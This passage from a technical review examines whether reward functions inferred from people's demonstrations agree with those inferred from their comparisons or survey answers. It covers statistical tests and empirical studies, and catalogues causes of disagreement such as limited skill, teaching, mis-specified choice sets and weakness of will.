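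For demonstrations, this means the number of different environments matters more than the number of trips. A thousand trips between the same home and office are all choices from the same set of routes. If the back road is prettier, the driver will often take it even when it is slower, and the fitted reward will understate how much she minds a lost minute. Her answers about unfamiliar routes won't show the same effect, so the test may report a conflict. The second group's 100 flight bookings were also all chosen from one set of options, which is another reason to treat the 1-in-7,500 figure with caution.

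One remedy is to add a constant for each product, or for each road, that absorbs its hidden appeal. This requires the recorded features to vary while the hidden ones stay fixed, as when tolls and traffic on the same roads change from day to day. Helveston and colleagues tested this remedy in the two cases where the correlation was present and the survey value was either the same or double. With ten menus of five products, false rejections of identical preferences fell from 94% to 9%, and the test detected the doubled survey value every time. With three menus of two products, false rejections fell from 77% to 3%, but the test detected the doubled value only 23% of the time, because with so few menus the constants use up most of the information that could have revealed a conflict.

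### Demonstrations with many steps

For a driver, β also affects planning, so changing it might seem to do more than rescale her coefficients. But multiplying both equations of the soft-optimal policy by β gives

βQ(s, a) = βR(s, a) + expected βV(next state)

βV(s) = log Σ exp(βQ(s, b)).

β appears only in products with R, Q and V, so the policy depends only on the scaled reward βR. Trips, like bookings, therefore determine only the product of β and the weights. The analyst can write θ for the coefficients in the comparisons and μθ for those in the demonstrations, and maximize

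Σ log P(answer | θ) + Σ log π(action | state, μθ),

where π is the soft-optimal policy for a driver with coefficients μθ. Setting μ to 1 gives the model with a single β, and replacing μθ with an unrelated set of coefficients gives the model with different weights. The test has K − 1 degrees of freedom as before.

This count assumes that each source can determine every weight. If the driver's comparisons include only toll-free roads, they determine one coefficient, and her trips determine two. The separate models then have three parameters that the data can determine, and so does the pooled model (the two weights and μ), which leaves no degrees of freedom. The statistic is always zero in this case, so using K − 1 = 1 would wrongly suggest that the shared reward had been tested. The same problem arises with a bonus for every step, which comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine.

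The chi-squared distribution also assumes that recorded actions are independent given the state, but a driver following a detour may make five unusual turns for one reason. Simulating the distribution of the statistic is safer. The analyst generates answers and trips from the fitted pooled model, refits the pooled and separate models, records the statistic, and repeats this several hundred times. To reproduce the effect of having few environments, the simulation must also give each road a random hidden appeal, drawn once per data set and shared by all the trips. Otherwise the simulated trips will be more independent than the real ones, and the test will still reject too often.

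### When the reward is a neural network

Counting parameters doesn't work for a neural network, because many settings of its parameters produce the same reward and training usually stops before the likelihood reaches its maximum. Two separate networks will also fit the training data at least as well as one shared network, whether or not the sources agree.

The analyst can use held-out data instead of the chi-squared distribution. The analyst trains one network with a single β for both sources, one network with a β for each source, and two separate networks. All three models predict answers and demonstrations from new people. If a separate β improves the predictions but separate networks do not improve them further, there is no sign of a conflict beyond noise. Suppose that with 40 new people the shared network with two βs scores −612 and the separate networks score −604, an average gain of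 0.2 per person. If the gains vary between people with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.24, so the difference could easily be chance. The analyst should also retrain each model from several random starting points, because randomness in training alone could produce a gain of this size.

*Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson, 2026) uses held-out data to check a joint model of over 80,000 recorded trips by 100 people and about 622 survey scenarios. The model's average accuracy was between 80% and 82%. This shows that the joint model predicts well, but the analyst must also score separate models on the same held-out choices to test whether the weights are shared.

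This comparison is biased in favour of sharing when data are scarce, because each separate network learns from only one source. A small conflict may harm the shared network's predictions less than the additional data improve them. Partial pooling is again a compromise, in which the reward for each source is a shared network plus a small correction network, and larger corrections are penalised more. If predictions for new people are best when the penalty is so strong that the corrections vanish, the data contain no usable evidence of a conflict. Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg (2010), in *Reality Check*, take a related approach. Their hierarchical model combines survey answers with individual purchases to bring the estimated weights closer to those in the market.

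A Bayesian comparison asks how probable each model makes the data, averaged over its prior. With independent priors for the two sources under separate weights, the ratio in favour of shared weights is

P(demonstrations | comparisons, shared weights) / P(demonstrations | separate weights).

The numerator of the ratio is the prediction for the demonstrations, averaged over the posterior from the comparisons. The denominator is the prediction from the prior alone, because the comparisons are irrelevant to the demonstrations if the weights are separate. Unlike a p-value, this ratio can provide positive evidence that the weights are shared.

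But it depends heavily on the prior. The second group's bookings favour separate weights by about 150 to 1 if every value of an hour from \$0 to \$200 is equally plausible under separate weights. Extending the range to \$2,000 lowers the ratio to about 15 to 1, because the model then spreads its probability over many values that predict the bookings badly. Both ratios assume that the weights from the comparisons are exact and that the prior on β is the same in both models. For a neural network, few people have firm views about a sensible prior, and the averages are very hard to compute, so the held-out comparison is usually more practical.

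## Do people's judgements predict what they do?

The flight bookings and the driver's trips are invented examples. Real data for the same tests are scarce, because researchers have rarely recorded people doing a task and then asked the same people to judge different ways of doing it. The closest studies used driving simulators. Economists have far more data, but the survey answers and the purchases often come from different people.

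### Driving and being driven

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile simulated route as they would on real roads. In a later session, the same students rode as passengers while the simulated car handled some of the same traffic situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, a copy of another participant's driving, and a replay of the student's own. The students didn't know that one of the styles was theirs. Some people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving from its jerks and early braking, so the researchers smoothed the recordings and changed the scenery.

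The students rated each style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also scored every drive for defensiveness by averaging measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at intersections.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four situations. The styles they preferred were on average more defensive than the way they had driven (p = 0.012). Yet in each situation, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and between 46% and 67% misidentified which style that was. The defensiveness of the preferred style correlated at 0.86 with the defensiveness of the style people thought was their own, but the latter correlated at only 0.40 with the defensiveness of their actual driving. One student watched a replay of their own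 lane change and said the car had left more room than they would have.

Noise alone could explain the count of nine. If every student really preferred their own style but mistakenly rated another one highest one time in five, about 59% of them would do so at least once over four situations, and nine out of 15 is 60%. The lean towards defensive driving is better evidence of a systematic difference, because there is no obvious reason for random errors to favour one direction. But it was significant in only two of the four situations. In one of the others, several students had driven more defensively than the car's defensive style, so the average preferred style was more aggressive than the average student. The p-value also treats about 60 preferences as independent, although they came from only 15 people.

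Basu and colleagues did not fit a reward to either source, so their study does not test whether a reward learned from one predicts the other. A single defensiveness score can't show which weights differ, since a driver who keeps a long distance but takes corners fast may score the same as one who follows closely but corners slowly. A replay also contains the driver's mistakes. If she brakes late because her attention wandered, she may prefer a car that brakes on time even though her weights are the same when she drives and when she judges. A fairer test would fit a reward to her driving, generate a new drive from that reward, and ask her to judge the result.

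The same problem affects a later, larger study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 42 people for a simulator with a moving platform, but ten dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 32. Participants steered along a winding rural road while the computer controlled the speed. The researchers secretly recorded them while they thought they were just getting to know the route. Participants then rode in a car that either replayed their steering or used one of three programmed styles. The passive style was gentle in curves and moved away from oncoming trucks, the "rail" style held the centre of the lane, and the sportive style cut corners.

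| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Rail | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Replay of own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sportive | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

On average, the sportive style was the only one people liked less than their own steering. This may be partly because they disliked their own unsteadiness. Human drivers seldom keep strictly to the centre of a lane, yet participants rated the rail car as more reliable than the replay of their own driving (4.16 out of 5 against 3.74). Comfort ratings also varied much more for the replay than for the passive style (standard deviations of 2.46 and 1.41), as one would expect if only some people drive in a way that is pleasant to sit through.

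A model of someone's driving can avoid the jerkiness of replaying it. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the driving of 30 people to summarise a driving style in three numbers. From these numbers, the network predicts a person's speed, following distance and lane changes, which ordinary controllers then carry out smoothly. Another 24 people drove the simulator and then rode in cars whose driving styles included more aggressive and more cautious versions of their own. How strongly they preferred a style like their own depended on their personality, how similar they thought the car's driving was to theirs, and whether they drove fast.

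Schrum and colleagues found differences between people that make it unlikely a learner could predict preferences from driving by adding a constant, as it could if everyone wanted a car slightly more defensive than themselves. The network in their study imitates behaviour without learning a reward, so the study also does not show whether one set of reward weights could explain both the driving and the ratings.

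### Pizza in a survey and in a shop

Economists do fit weights to both sources. *The Structure of Consumer Taste Heterogeneity in Revealed vs. Stated Preference Data* (Keane and Wasi, 2013) goes beyond the usual comparison of average weights to test whether tastes vary between people in the same way in surveys and in shops. This requires many choices from each person. The paper uses two Australian surveys about pizza delivery services, with 178 and 328 respondents, and three years of frozen pizza purchases by 129 households at a large store in Eau Claire, Wisconsin. The table compares the larger survey with the purchases.

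| | Survey | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person or household | 32 | 15 to 60 |
| Options at each choice | 2 | 72 to 96 |
| Price elasticity of demand | about −0.7 | −2.3 |
| People who showed no sensitivity to price | 54% | 11% |

An elasticity of −0.7 means that a 1% rise in price reduces demand by about 0.7%. Shoppers therefore responded to price more than three times as strongly as survey respondents. For the last row, Keane and Wasi counted the people whose choices cost, on average, at least as much as the alternatives.

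The gap in elasticity does not by itself prove a difference in tastes, because elasticity also depends on the price at which it is measured, and the researchers set the prices in the survey. In an example with two competing sellers, Keane and Wasi show that the same tastes give an elasticity of −1.33 at the market price of 4 and −0.67 at an experimental price of 2.5.

The pattern of individual tastes is harder to explain by a difference in noise. Respondents with a large coefficient on price always had a small one on freshness, and those with a large coefficient on freshness had a fairly small one on price. If the survey differed from the shop only in how noisy people were, respondents with a large coefficient on one should also tend to have a large one on the other, because a person's β scales all of that person's coefficients together.

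The raw answers contain the same pattern. Of the 328 respondents, 27 chose the cheaper service all 32 times and 24 always chose the one with fresh ingredients. Another 62 consistently followed some other single feature, such as hot delivery. Only 31 appeared to choose at random. Low β describes those 31 well, but it doesn't describe people who always chose the cheaper service, because their answers were consistent. Keane and Wasi found little sign in the purchases of people either following a single feature or choosing at random.

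Averaging people's coefficients would hide this difference. If some people consider only price and others only freshness, their average coefficients resemble those of one person who trades price off against freshness. Keane and Wasi report that they would not have readily seen the difference if they had used only the most popular model of varied tastes. That model assumes that each coefficient follows a bell curve across the population, which pulls its estimates for unusual people towards the middle.

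The study's weakness is that the survey respondents and the shoppers were different people, in different countries, choosing different products. Keane and Wasi argue that a dollar or a topping should be worth the same whether the pizza is frozen or delivered. This is reasonable for one person, but Australians who join survey panels may still differ from households in Wisconsin. Keane and Wasi also point to similar one-feature and random answers in surveys on eight other kinds of product, so the survey pattern probably isn't due to pizza or this particular group, but they had no comparable purchase data for those products. The study is therefore good evidence that survey tastes and market tastes can have different distributions, but it can't show how well any one person's answers predict that person's shopping.

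### What people would pay, and what they do pay

Comparisons of averages have produced more agreement. Many studies cannot reject equal average weights once β is allowed to differ, as in the pooling tests in the previous section. The largest collection of evidence concerns goods that governments usually provide, such as clean air, parks and places to fish. *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies* (Carson, Flores and colleagues, 1996) gathered 83 studies that valued essentially the same good in two ways. One was contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people how much they would pay. The other was to infer a value from behaviour, such as how far anglers travel to a lake or how much more buyers pay for houses where the air is clean.

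For each of 616 pairs of estimates, they divided the survey value by the behavioural value. A ratio of 1 means the two values are equal. Differences in β largely cancel out when a value is expressed in dollars, as they did for the value of an hour.

| Data | Mean ratio (95% interval) | Median ratio | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 616 comparisons | 0.89 (0.81–0.96) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Without the highest and lowest 5% | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | 0.75 | 0.88 |
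| One average ratio per study | 0.92 (0.81–1.03) | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The survey value was below the behavioural one in almost 70% of comparisons, although one might expect people to promise more than they would pay, since promising costs nothing. Most of the gaps were modest, but some were very large, which the average does not show.

The mean ratio is only a rough guide, because it depends on which value is divided by the other. If Carson and colleagues divide the behavioural value by the survey value instead, the mean for all comparisons is 5.67, which makes the survey values look far too low. This happens because a survey value one twentieth of the behavioural one enters the first average as 0.05 but the second as 20. The median doesn't have this problem, since inverting the ratios only changes it from 0.75 to about 1.34.

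The high correlations also overstate how well a survey predicts behaviour. The goods range from a day's fishing to a reduction in the risk of death, and even two very rough methods would agree about which of those is worth more. A reward has to capture smaller differences, such as the difference in value between two similar fishing sites. These are harder to measure, and a correlation across all the goods is little evidence that a survey can measure them.

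Agreement depended on how researchers measured the behaviour. Survey values were about 20% lower than those from models of travel to a single site, about 30% lower than those from models of several sites, and a little under 40% lower than those from house prices. On average, they did not differ from values in real or simulated markets, although some of those markets gave people an incentive to let others pay. An analyst's assumptions can matter even more. One study, designed to show how strongly these assumptions affect both kinds of estimate, produced four of the ten largest ratios and seven of the ten smallest.

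Carson and colleagues therefore treat both values as uncertain estimates and do not use behaviour as the standard for judging the other. Their collection leaves out private goods, for which Keane and Wasi say the results are more mixed.

### Health choices

Average values cannot show whether a survey predicts what a particular person will do. Health researchers have tested this with discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between hypothetical treatments, vaccines or screening programmes. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, searched six databases for studies that compared predictions from these experiments with real decisions. They found 14 studies, 10 of which had enough information about individuals for their results to be combined.

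The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 89% of people who accepted the real offer (95% interval 77% to 95%), but only 52% of those who declined it (32% to 72%). An earlier review that pooled six studies found 88% and 34%.

How useful this is depends on how many people accept. The table applies the two pooled rates to 1,000 people.

| People who accept | Predicted to accept | Correct predictions | Correct if everyone gets the more common answer |
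|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 808 | 816 | 800 |
| 500 | 685 | 705 | 500 |
| 200 | 562 | 594 | 800 |

If 800 people accept, the predicted total is almost exactly right, but only because the 96 people wrongly predicted to accept roughly offset the 88 wrongly predicted to decline. For predicting what each person will do, the survey is barely better than assuming that everyone will accept. If only 200 accept, the survey predicts nearly three times as many acceptances as there are. The two error rates would probably change with the share who accept, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

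The studies' results also varied by much more than chance would explain. Zhang and colleagues found that experiments on prevention, such as vaccination, were better than experiments on treatment at identifying people who would accept. Experiments run in clinics were better at identifying people who would decline, as were those analysed with a model that let tastes and noise vary between people. These influences are hard to separate with only ten studies in the pool. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, a study outside the pool, reports correct predictions for more than 93% of choices when the model allows for differences in both tastes and noise, but it describes those choices as mimicking real-world decisions.

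The main limitation for testing a reward is that the real decision was usually whether to accept a single offer. A model with the wrong trade-offs can still predict that decision, as long as it correctly ranks the offer above or below refusing. For example, someone who would wait at most one hour for a vaccine and someone who would wait up to five will both accept one offered immediately. Zhang and colleagues note that none of the 14 studies tested trade-offs, such as willingness to pay, against real behaviour.

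### Choices and descriptions in words

Two studies from 2026 compare people's choices with their own descriptions of what they want. They are only indirect evidence about demonstrations and comparisons, because a written description is neither. It comes without a set of options, so the choice models used so far do not assign it a probability, and a reader or a language model has to interpret it first. The studies' other data are choices between two lotteries or ratings of chatbot answers, both of which are judgements of options that somebody else produced. One could call a lottery choice with real money at stake a one-step demonstration, but then the lottery study would contain no comparisons.

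In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Participants could look at their earlier choices while writing, and their bonus could depend on the AI's choices. They then made 13 new, similar choices themselves. Ellis and Huang asked the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to predict these new choices from different sets of information.

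| Information about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| AI-written description based on the 13 choices | 73% |
| 13 earlier choices, with a fitted utility model instead of the AI | 75% |

The utility model, a one-parameter reward for money with Boltzmann errors, did about as well as the AI given the same choices. The instructions gave two thirds of the improvement over no information that the choices gave. Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. GPT-5.4 gave similar results for the main comparison.

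Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. The AI-written descriptions support this by showing that text can contain nearly everything the choices reveal. These descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human instructions. But being long and written by an AI was not enough, since GPT-5.4's descriptions predicted no better than those written by people.

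The choices predicted better for 46% of participants, the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Most of this difference between people could be chance. The two predictions disagreed on about a quarter of the questions, and the average gap implies that the one based on choices was right in about 57% of these disagreements. If that rate were the same for everybody, random variation over 13 questions would put the choices ahead for about 48% of people and the instructions ahead for 30%, with 22% tied.

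Better evidence of individual differences comes from people whose choices violate expected utility theory. For example, someone may take a sure sum over an 80% chance of a larger one, but then take a 20% chance of the larger sum over a 25% chance of the smaller. Both chances are a quarter of what they were, so a person who maximises expected utility would not switch. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such patterns per person. Each additional pattern reduced the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 percentage points and from choices by 2.6. Participants were also poor judges of which source described them better. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% let the more accurate AI choose for them, which is not significantly better than chance.

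*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied a less controlled setting with many more judgements. It used PRISM, a public dataset in which participants first rated how important seven qualities of a chatbot's answers were to them, including factuality, safety and creativity. The participants then held several conversations, each beginning with up to four language models answering the same message, and rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

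The question was whether people who say that a quality matters more to them also reward it more in their ratings. To test this, a researcher has to measure how much of the quality each answer has, and Chen and colleagues did so in three ways:

| How they measured each quality | Extra reward from people who give it more importance |
|---|---|
| A feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality | 0.00 |
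| A combination of 12 text features, weighted by how well they predict what people perceive | 0.33 |
| Other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

The numbers are average rating points on standardised measures, from a statistical model that includes all three. The first is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two are significant. On the third measure, people who say they care about safety give higher ratings to models that other people consider safe. The first measure alone would suggest that stated priorities are unrelated to ratings. A general liking for good models does not explain the link, because the link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with opinions about a different quality.

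Even the strongest link is small compared with the 52 points between the highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.6 more points, and the initial survey had not asked about length. But people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations did give length less weight later.

The comparison of the three measures was also exploratory. Chen and colleagues had planned the test with text features as their main test, and it found no significant link. They had planned the test with other participants' opinions as a secondary check, and they added the combination of features and the comparison afterwards. In a separate test on held-out conversations, the most useful kind of personal information raised the accuracy of predicted choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of shared tastes raised it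 by 1.11. With a median of six conversations per person, there was too little data to estimate individual weights well.

### Averages, individuals and measures

Survey answers often predict a group's average behaviour quite well, at least in the economic studies. Driving is an exception, since people on average preferred a calmer style than their own. But the averages can match even when no individual's answers match their behaviour. Suppose half the travellers in a group value an hour at \$50 in comparisons and at \$150 when they book, and the other half do the reverse. The group's average is \$100 in both sources, yet each traveller's answers differ from their bookings by a factor of three. A car or an assistant that serves one person needs that person's weights.

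Individual predictions were consistently weaker, but it is unclear how much of that is noise. None of these studies compared the accuracy of its individual predictions with the highest accuracy possible given how consistently people answer repeated questions. If people would repeat only 70% of their lottery choices, for example, no method could predict more than about 82% of them, and the utility model's 75% would be close to the best possible. The clearest sign of something other than noise is that some survey respondents always followed a single feature, but nobody has matching purchases for those respondents. Basu and colleagues and Haselberger and colleagues had both sources from the same people but fitted no weights, while Keane and Wasi fitted weights to both sources but had different people in each.

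In almost every case, whether judgements predicted behaviour depended on the measure. Survey values agreed with markets but fell below house prices, and stated priorities predicted ratings of chatbots only when other people's opinions defined the qualities. Similarly, if the driver says that safety matters most to her and the reward measures safety by speed alone, her trips could seem to contradict her even though she always keeps a long distance from the car in front. An analyst who tries several measures and reports the one with the best agreement will overstate how well judgements predict behaviour, so analysts should fix the measure before the test or check it on people whose data they did not use to choose it.

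## What causes a failed check?

Suppose the driver's answers about complete trips imply that a euro of toll is as bad as two minutes on the road. At β = 1, she should then take the motorway on 88% of mornings, but her trips split evenly between the motorway and the back road. A lower β for driving doesn't explain the split, because when two free roads differ by two minutes, she takes the faster one 88% of the time. A reward fitted to her trips makes a euro of toll as bad as 2.5 minutes.

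That number doesn't explain the conflict. The cause may be how she drives, how she answers, the analyst's model of either, or what she wants at different moments. Most of the causes below could have produced this split, and they require different follow-up experiments.

### Limited skill

The driver may try to take the motorway on 88% of mornings but fail to merge into heavy traffic on 43% of those, and carry on to the back road. She then ends up on the motorway about half the time. A learner that treats each failed merge as a choice to take the back road will overestimate how much she minds tolls.

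Physical effort can distort demonstrations in the same way. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared two groups of 12 people who taught a robot. The group that guided it by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, and the group that answered comparisons rated it at 3.8. A tired person may cut a demonstration short even if she thinks a longer path is better.

If limited skill is the cause, predictions fail where the task is hard to carry out and succeed where it is easy. The driver's trips would match her answers on quiet mornings but not in rush hour. Repeating the trips doesn't help, because someone who can't merge this week probably can't merge next week. The deciding experiment is to have her pick the route while a driving assistant does the merging. If she then takes the motorway 88% of the time, skill was the problem. The students who preferred a car that drove more calmly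 than they did could take a similar test, in which they set the following distance on a dial and the car controls its own speed.

### Teaching

People who know that someone is learning from them may act so as to be understood. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, start from an observer who assumes ordinary Boltzmann behaviour and infers a reward R from a trajectory j. A teacher favours trajectories that lead this observer to the right reward:

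P(teacher shows j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α.

At α = 0 the teacher picks a trajectory at random, and as α grows it becomes nearly certain to pick the most informative one. A trajectory's return affects this choice only through what the observer would infer from the trajectory, so the teacher may take a detour that nobody would take except to teach.

In one experiment by Ho and colleagues, 58 people crossed a grid to reach a goal. The grid had tiles of three colours, and participants knew which colours were safe and which lost the player two points. Some participants just played, while the others knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. Those showing the task made an average of 1.38 returns to places they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for those just playing, and they often looped between safe tiles of different colours. Noise doesn't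 explain the loops, since the ordinary planning model fitted these people worse than the teaching model even when it was allowed to behave more randomly.

A standard learner recovered the true reward better from the people who were showing, but Ho and colleagues prevented it from giving any coloured tile a positive weight. Without that limit, the learner could have inferred from the loops that safe tiles earn points. It would then have wrongly predicted that people prefer roundabout clips in comparisons.

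To test whether participants are teaching, the analyst can tell a randomly chosen half of them that a machine will learn from them and keep everything else the same. Detours that appear only in that half are teaching. The comparisons need the same test, because annotators may also be teaching. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

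Building teaching into the choice model can make a learner overconfident. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a person who walks on the pavement beside a lawn. If walking on the grass is allowed, an ordinary walker uses either surface equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a learner that assumes the person is walking normally assigns a probability of two thirds to the grass being off limits. A learner that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain that the grass is off limits, which is unjustified if the person was simply walking.

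Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is at least as harmful as the reverse, provided that teaching does not make a learner that expects ordinary behaviour do worse. When they reanalysed the data from Ho and colleagues, the learner that assumed ordinary behaviour did slightly but not significantly better than the one that assumed teaching, even with people who were teaching. They also point out that a model can predict behaviour better and still infer the reward worse. So if adding teaching to the model improves its score on held-out demonstrations, the analyst still has to check that the new reward predicts the comparisons better.

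### A wrong choice set

The driver's household may have two cars, but only one has the transponder the motorway requires. If she gets the car without it on 43% of mornings, her trips again split evenly. An analyst who assumes the motorway was always available will overestimate how much she minds tolls.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

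They then simulated such errors in grid worlds with lava. In one simulation, the person considered only paths that end at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". The learner also considered a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The person's best path was long and touched lava, so the learner inferred a badly wrong reward. Acting on that reward lowered the return by 0.67, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

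When the sets were chosen at random, the median loss from the error was zero for every type of mismatch. The average loss was highest when only the learner's set contained the best option and each set had options that the other lacked. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst available, and the learner moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

This cause produces failures only where the analyst's model includes an option that the person lacked or didn't notice, and the person's choices there may be consistent. If the person chose an option outside the assumed set, the analyst would see the error at once, but no choice directly reveals that the set contains an option the person didn't have. The analyst can settle the question by making the option available and visible, for example by putting a transponder in both cars or telling the driver about a road she doesn't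 know, and then recording more trips. Asking her which routes she considered is easier but relies on her memory.

### A wrong comparison model

The analyst may also be wrong about how people judge what they see. With L for the logistic function and β left out, the two main models for clips of behaviour are

summed reward: P(1 preferred to 2) = L(Σr₁ − Σr₂)

regret: P(1 preferred to 2) = L(regret₂ − regret₁), where regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)].

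Each term of the regret is the loss from taking one action instead of the best one available at that point. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates how this differs from summed reward with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One clip stops just before the car crashes into the wall, and the other shows the car escaping with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a penalty, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

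The paper tested the regret and summed-reward models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who had first learned a delivery game with known rewards in dollars, including 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. The average loss (negative log-likelihood) per held-out comparison was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for chance. Over all the comparisons, the regret model's advantage over summed reward adds up to about 90 units of log-likelihood. Everyone was judging by the same stated reward, so differences in what people wanted are unlikely to explain this advantage. However, the regret model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less true of novices.

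Using the wrong model of comparisons can make a fitted reward treat a means as an end. Suppose the driver compares clips of the first ten minutes of the motorway route and of the back road. Both clips last ten minutes, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. But she thinks about the rest of the journey and picks the motorway 88% of the time. A flexible reward fitted to these answers will add a bonus of 0.2 for each minute on the motorway. If the weights on minutes and tolls are already right, this bonus raises the predicted reward gap between the complete trips from 2 to 6, and the predicted share of motorway trips from 88% to 99.8%.

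*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves a stronger result for comparisons of single steps from the same state. If people judge each step by where it leads and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the paper's example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant stepping stone, with a reward of −1, to reach a large prize, and must then wait a long time before trying again. If the learned reward gives the stepping stone even a twentieth of the prize's reward, the agent maximizes the learned reward by staying on the stepping stone forever. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a comparison model that includes what the person expects to happen after a clip, and shows that a learner can then infer the person's goals, whatever the person expects.

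When this is the cause, predictions fail for clips that stop midway but succeed for complete trips from the same start, where the two models agree if outcomes are certain. The driver answered about complete trips, so this cause can't explain her even split. To test for it directly, the analyst can hold the reward fixed and change how people use it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this by showing people the summed reward or the regret of each clip, training them to follow a chosen model, and rewording the question. The first two methods brought people's answers close to the chosen model, while rewording had significant effects only for some models and settings. When people trained in one task moved on to another, their answers there did not follow one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue.

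### A missing feature

The back road may be prettier. If the scenery is worth two minutes to the driver, both routes have a return of −28, and she wants an even split. Her answers don't reflect this because she compared the routes on a map. The reward has no feature for scenery, so fitting it to her trips produces a larger penalty for tolls instead.

A low β can indicate a missing feature, but here the free roads keep it at 1. The clearest sign is that the errors vary with something the reward leaves out. If that is scenery, the driver's trips should shift towards the motorway in winter, when she drives in the dark. The analyst can then vary only the suspected feature, in both sources. If the driver's answers also split evenly when she watches videos of the two routes instead of looking at a map, scenery explains the conflict. If they stay at 88%, the analyst has to look for another feature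 or another cause.

### A different role, time or group

In the comparisons, the driver may have been choosing which route she would like a car to take for her. If she gets carsick, she could dislike a minute as a passenger 25% more than a minute at the wheel. If she dislikes tolls equally in both roles, a euro is worth two minutes to her as a passenger and 2.5 as a driver. The two rewards therefore differ, although each is correct for its role.

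Differences in time or group have similar effects. A driver's toll weight may have changed between the survey in March and the trips in June, or the answers and the trips may come from different people. In all these cases, each reward predicts new data from its own source well, and the gap closes once the analyst matches the sources. To find which difference is responsible, the analyst can collect both kinds of data from the same people in the same role and the same week, then change one of these at a time. To test the role, it may be enough to ask a driver which route she would rather drive and which she would rather be driven along.

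Groups can also interpret the question differently, and asking it again cannot reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend detecting it with interviews about how people understood the criterion and statistical tests for questions that work differently in different groups.

### Weakness of will, image and aspiration

Alice picks toast in comparisons but eats cake, perhaps because she weighs the same things differently when the cake is in front of her. Suppose cake gives her 3 more units of pleasure than toast now but does 4 more units of harm to her health later, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. At the table, she prefers cake by 3 − 2 = 1. When she answers on Monday about Friday's lunch, both effects are in the future, so she prefers toast by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Skalse and Abate cite much behavioural research in which people discount the near future more steeply than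 the distant future, whereas most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a constant discount rate.

She may also say toast to impress whoever is asking, or because it fits the person she would like to become. Weakness of will makes her choices depend on how far ahead she makes them, and concern for her image makes them depend on the audience. An analyst can vary the delay by having her order Friday's lunch on Monday, and the audience by having her answer anonymously and eat both alone and with friends. Aspiration is harder to detect because it may affect her choices even in private and at any delay.

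Even if these experiments show why the sources differ, people may still disagree about which one shows what she really wants. Some could argue that her meals count for more because she lives with their consequences, while her answers have no consequences for her. Others could reply that she might pay to have cake taken off the menu, which would be odd if she simply preferred cake. A single source can be just as ambiguous. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a person chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she chose them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

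### Answers constructed on the spot

People also answer questions on which they have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is common in human feedback on language models. They distinguish non-attitudes, where the person has no preference and answers because the task requires an answer, from constructed preferences, which the person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

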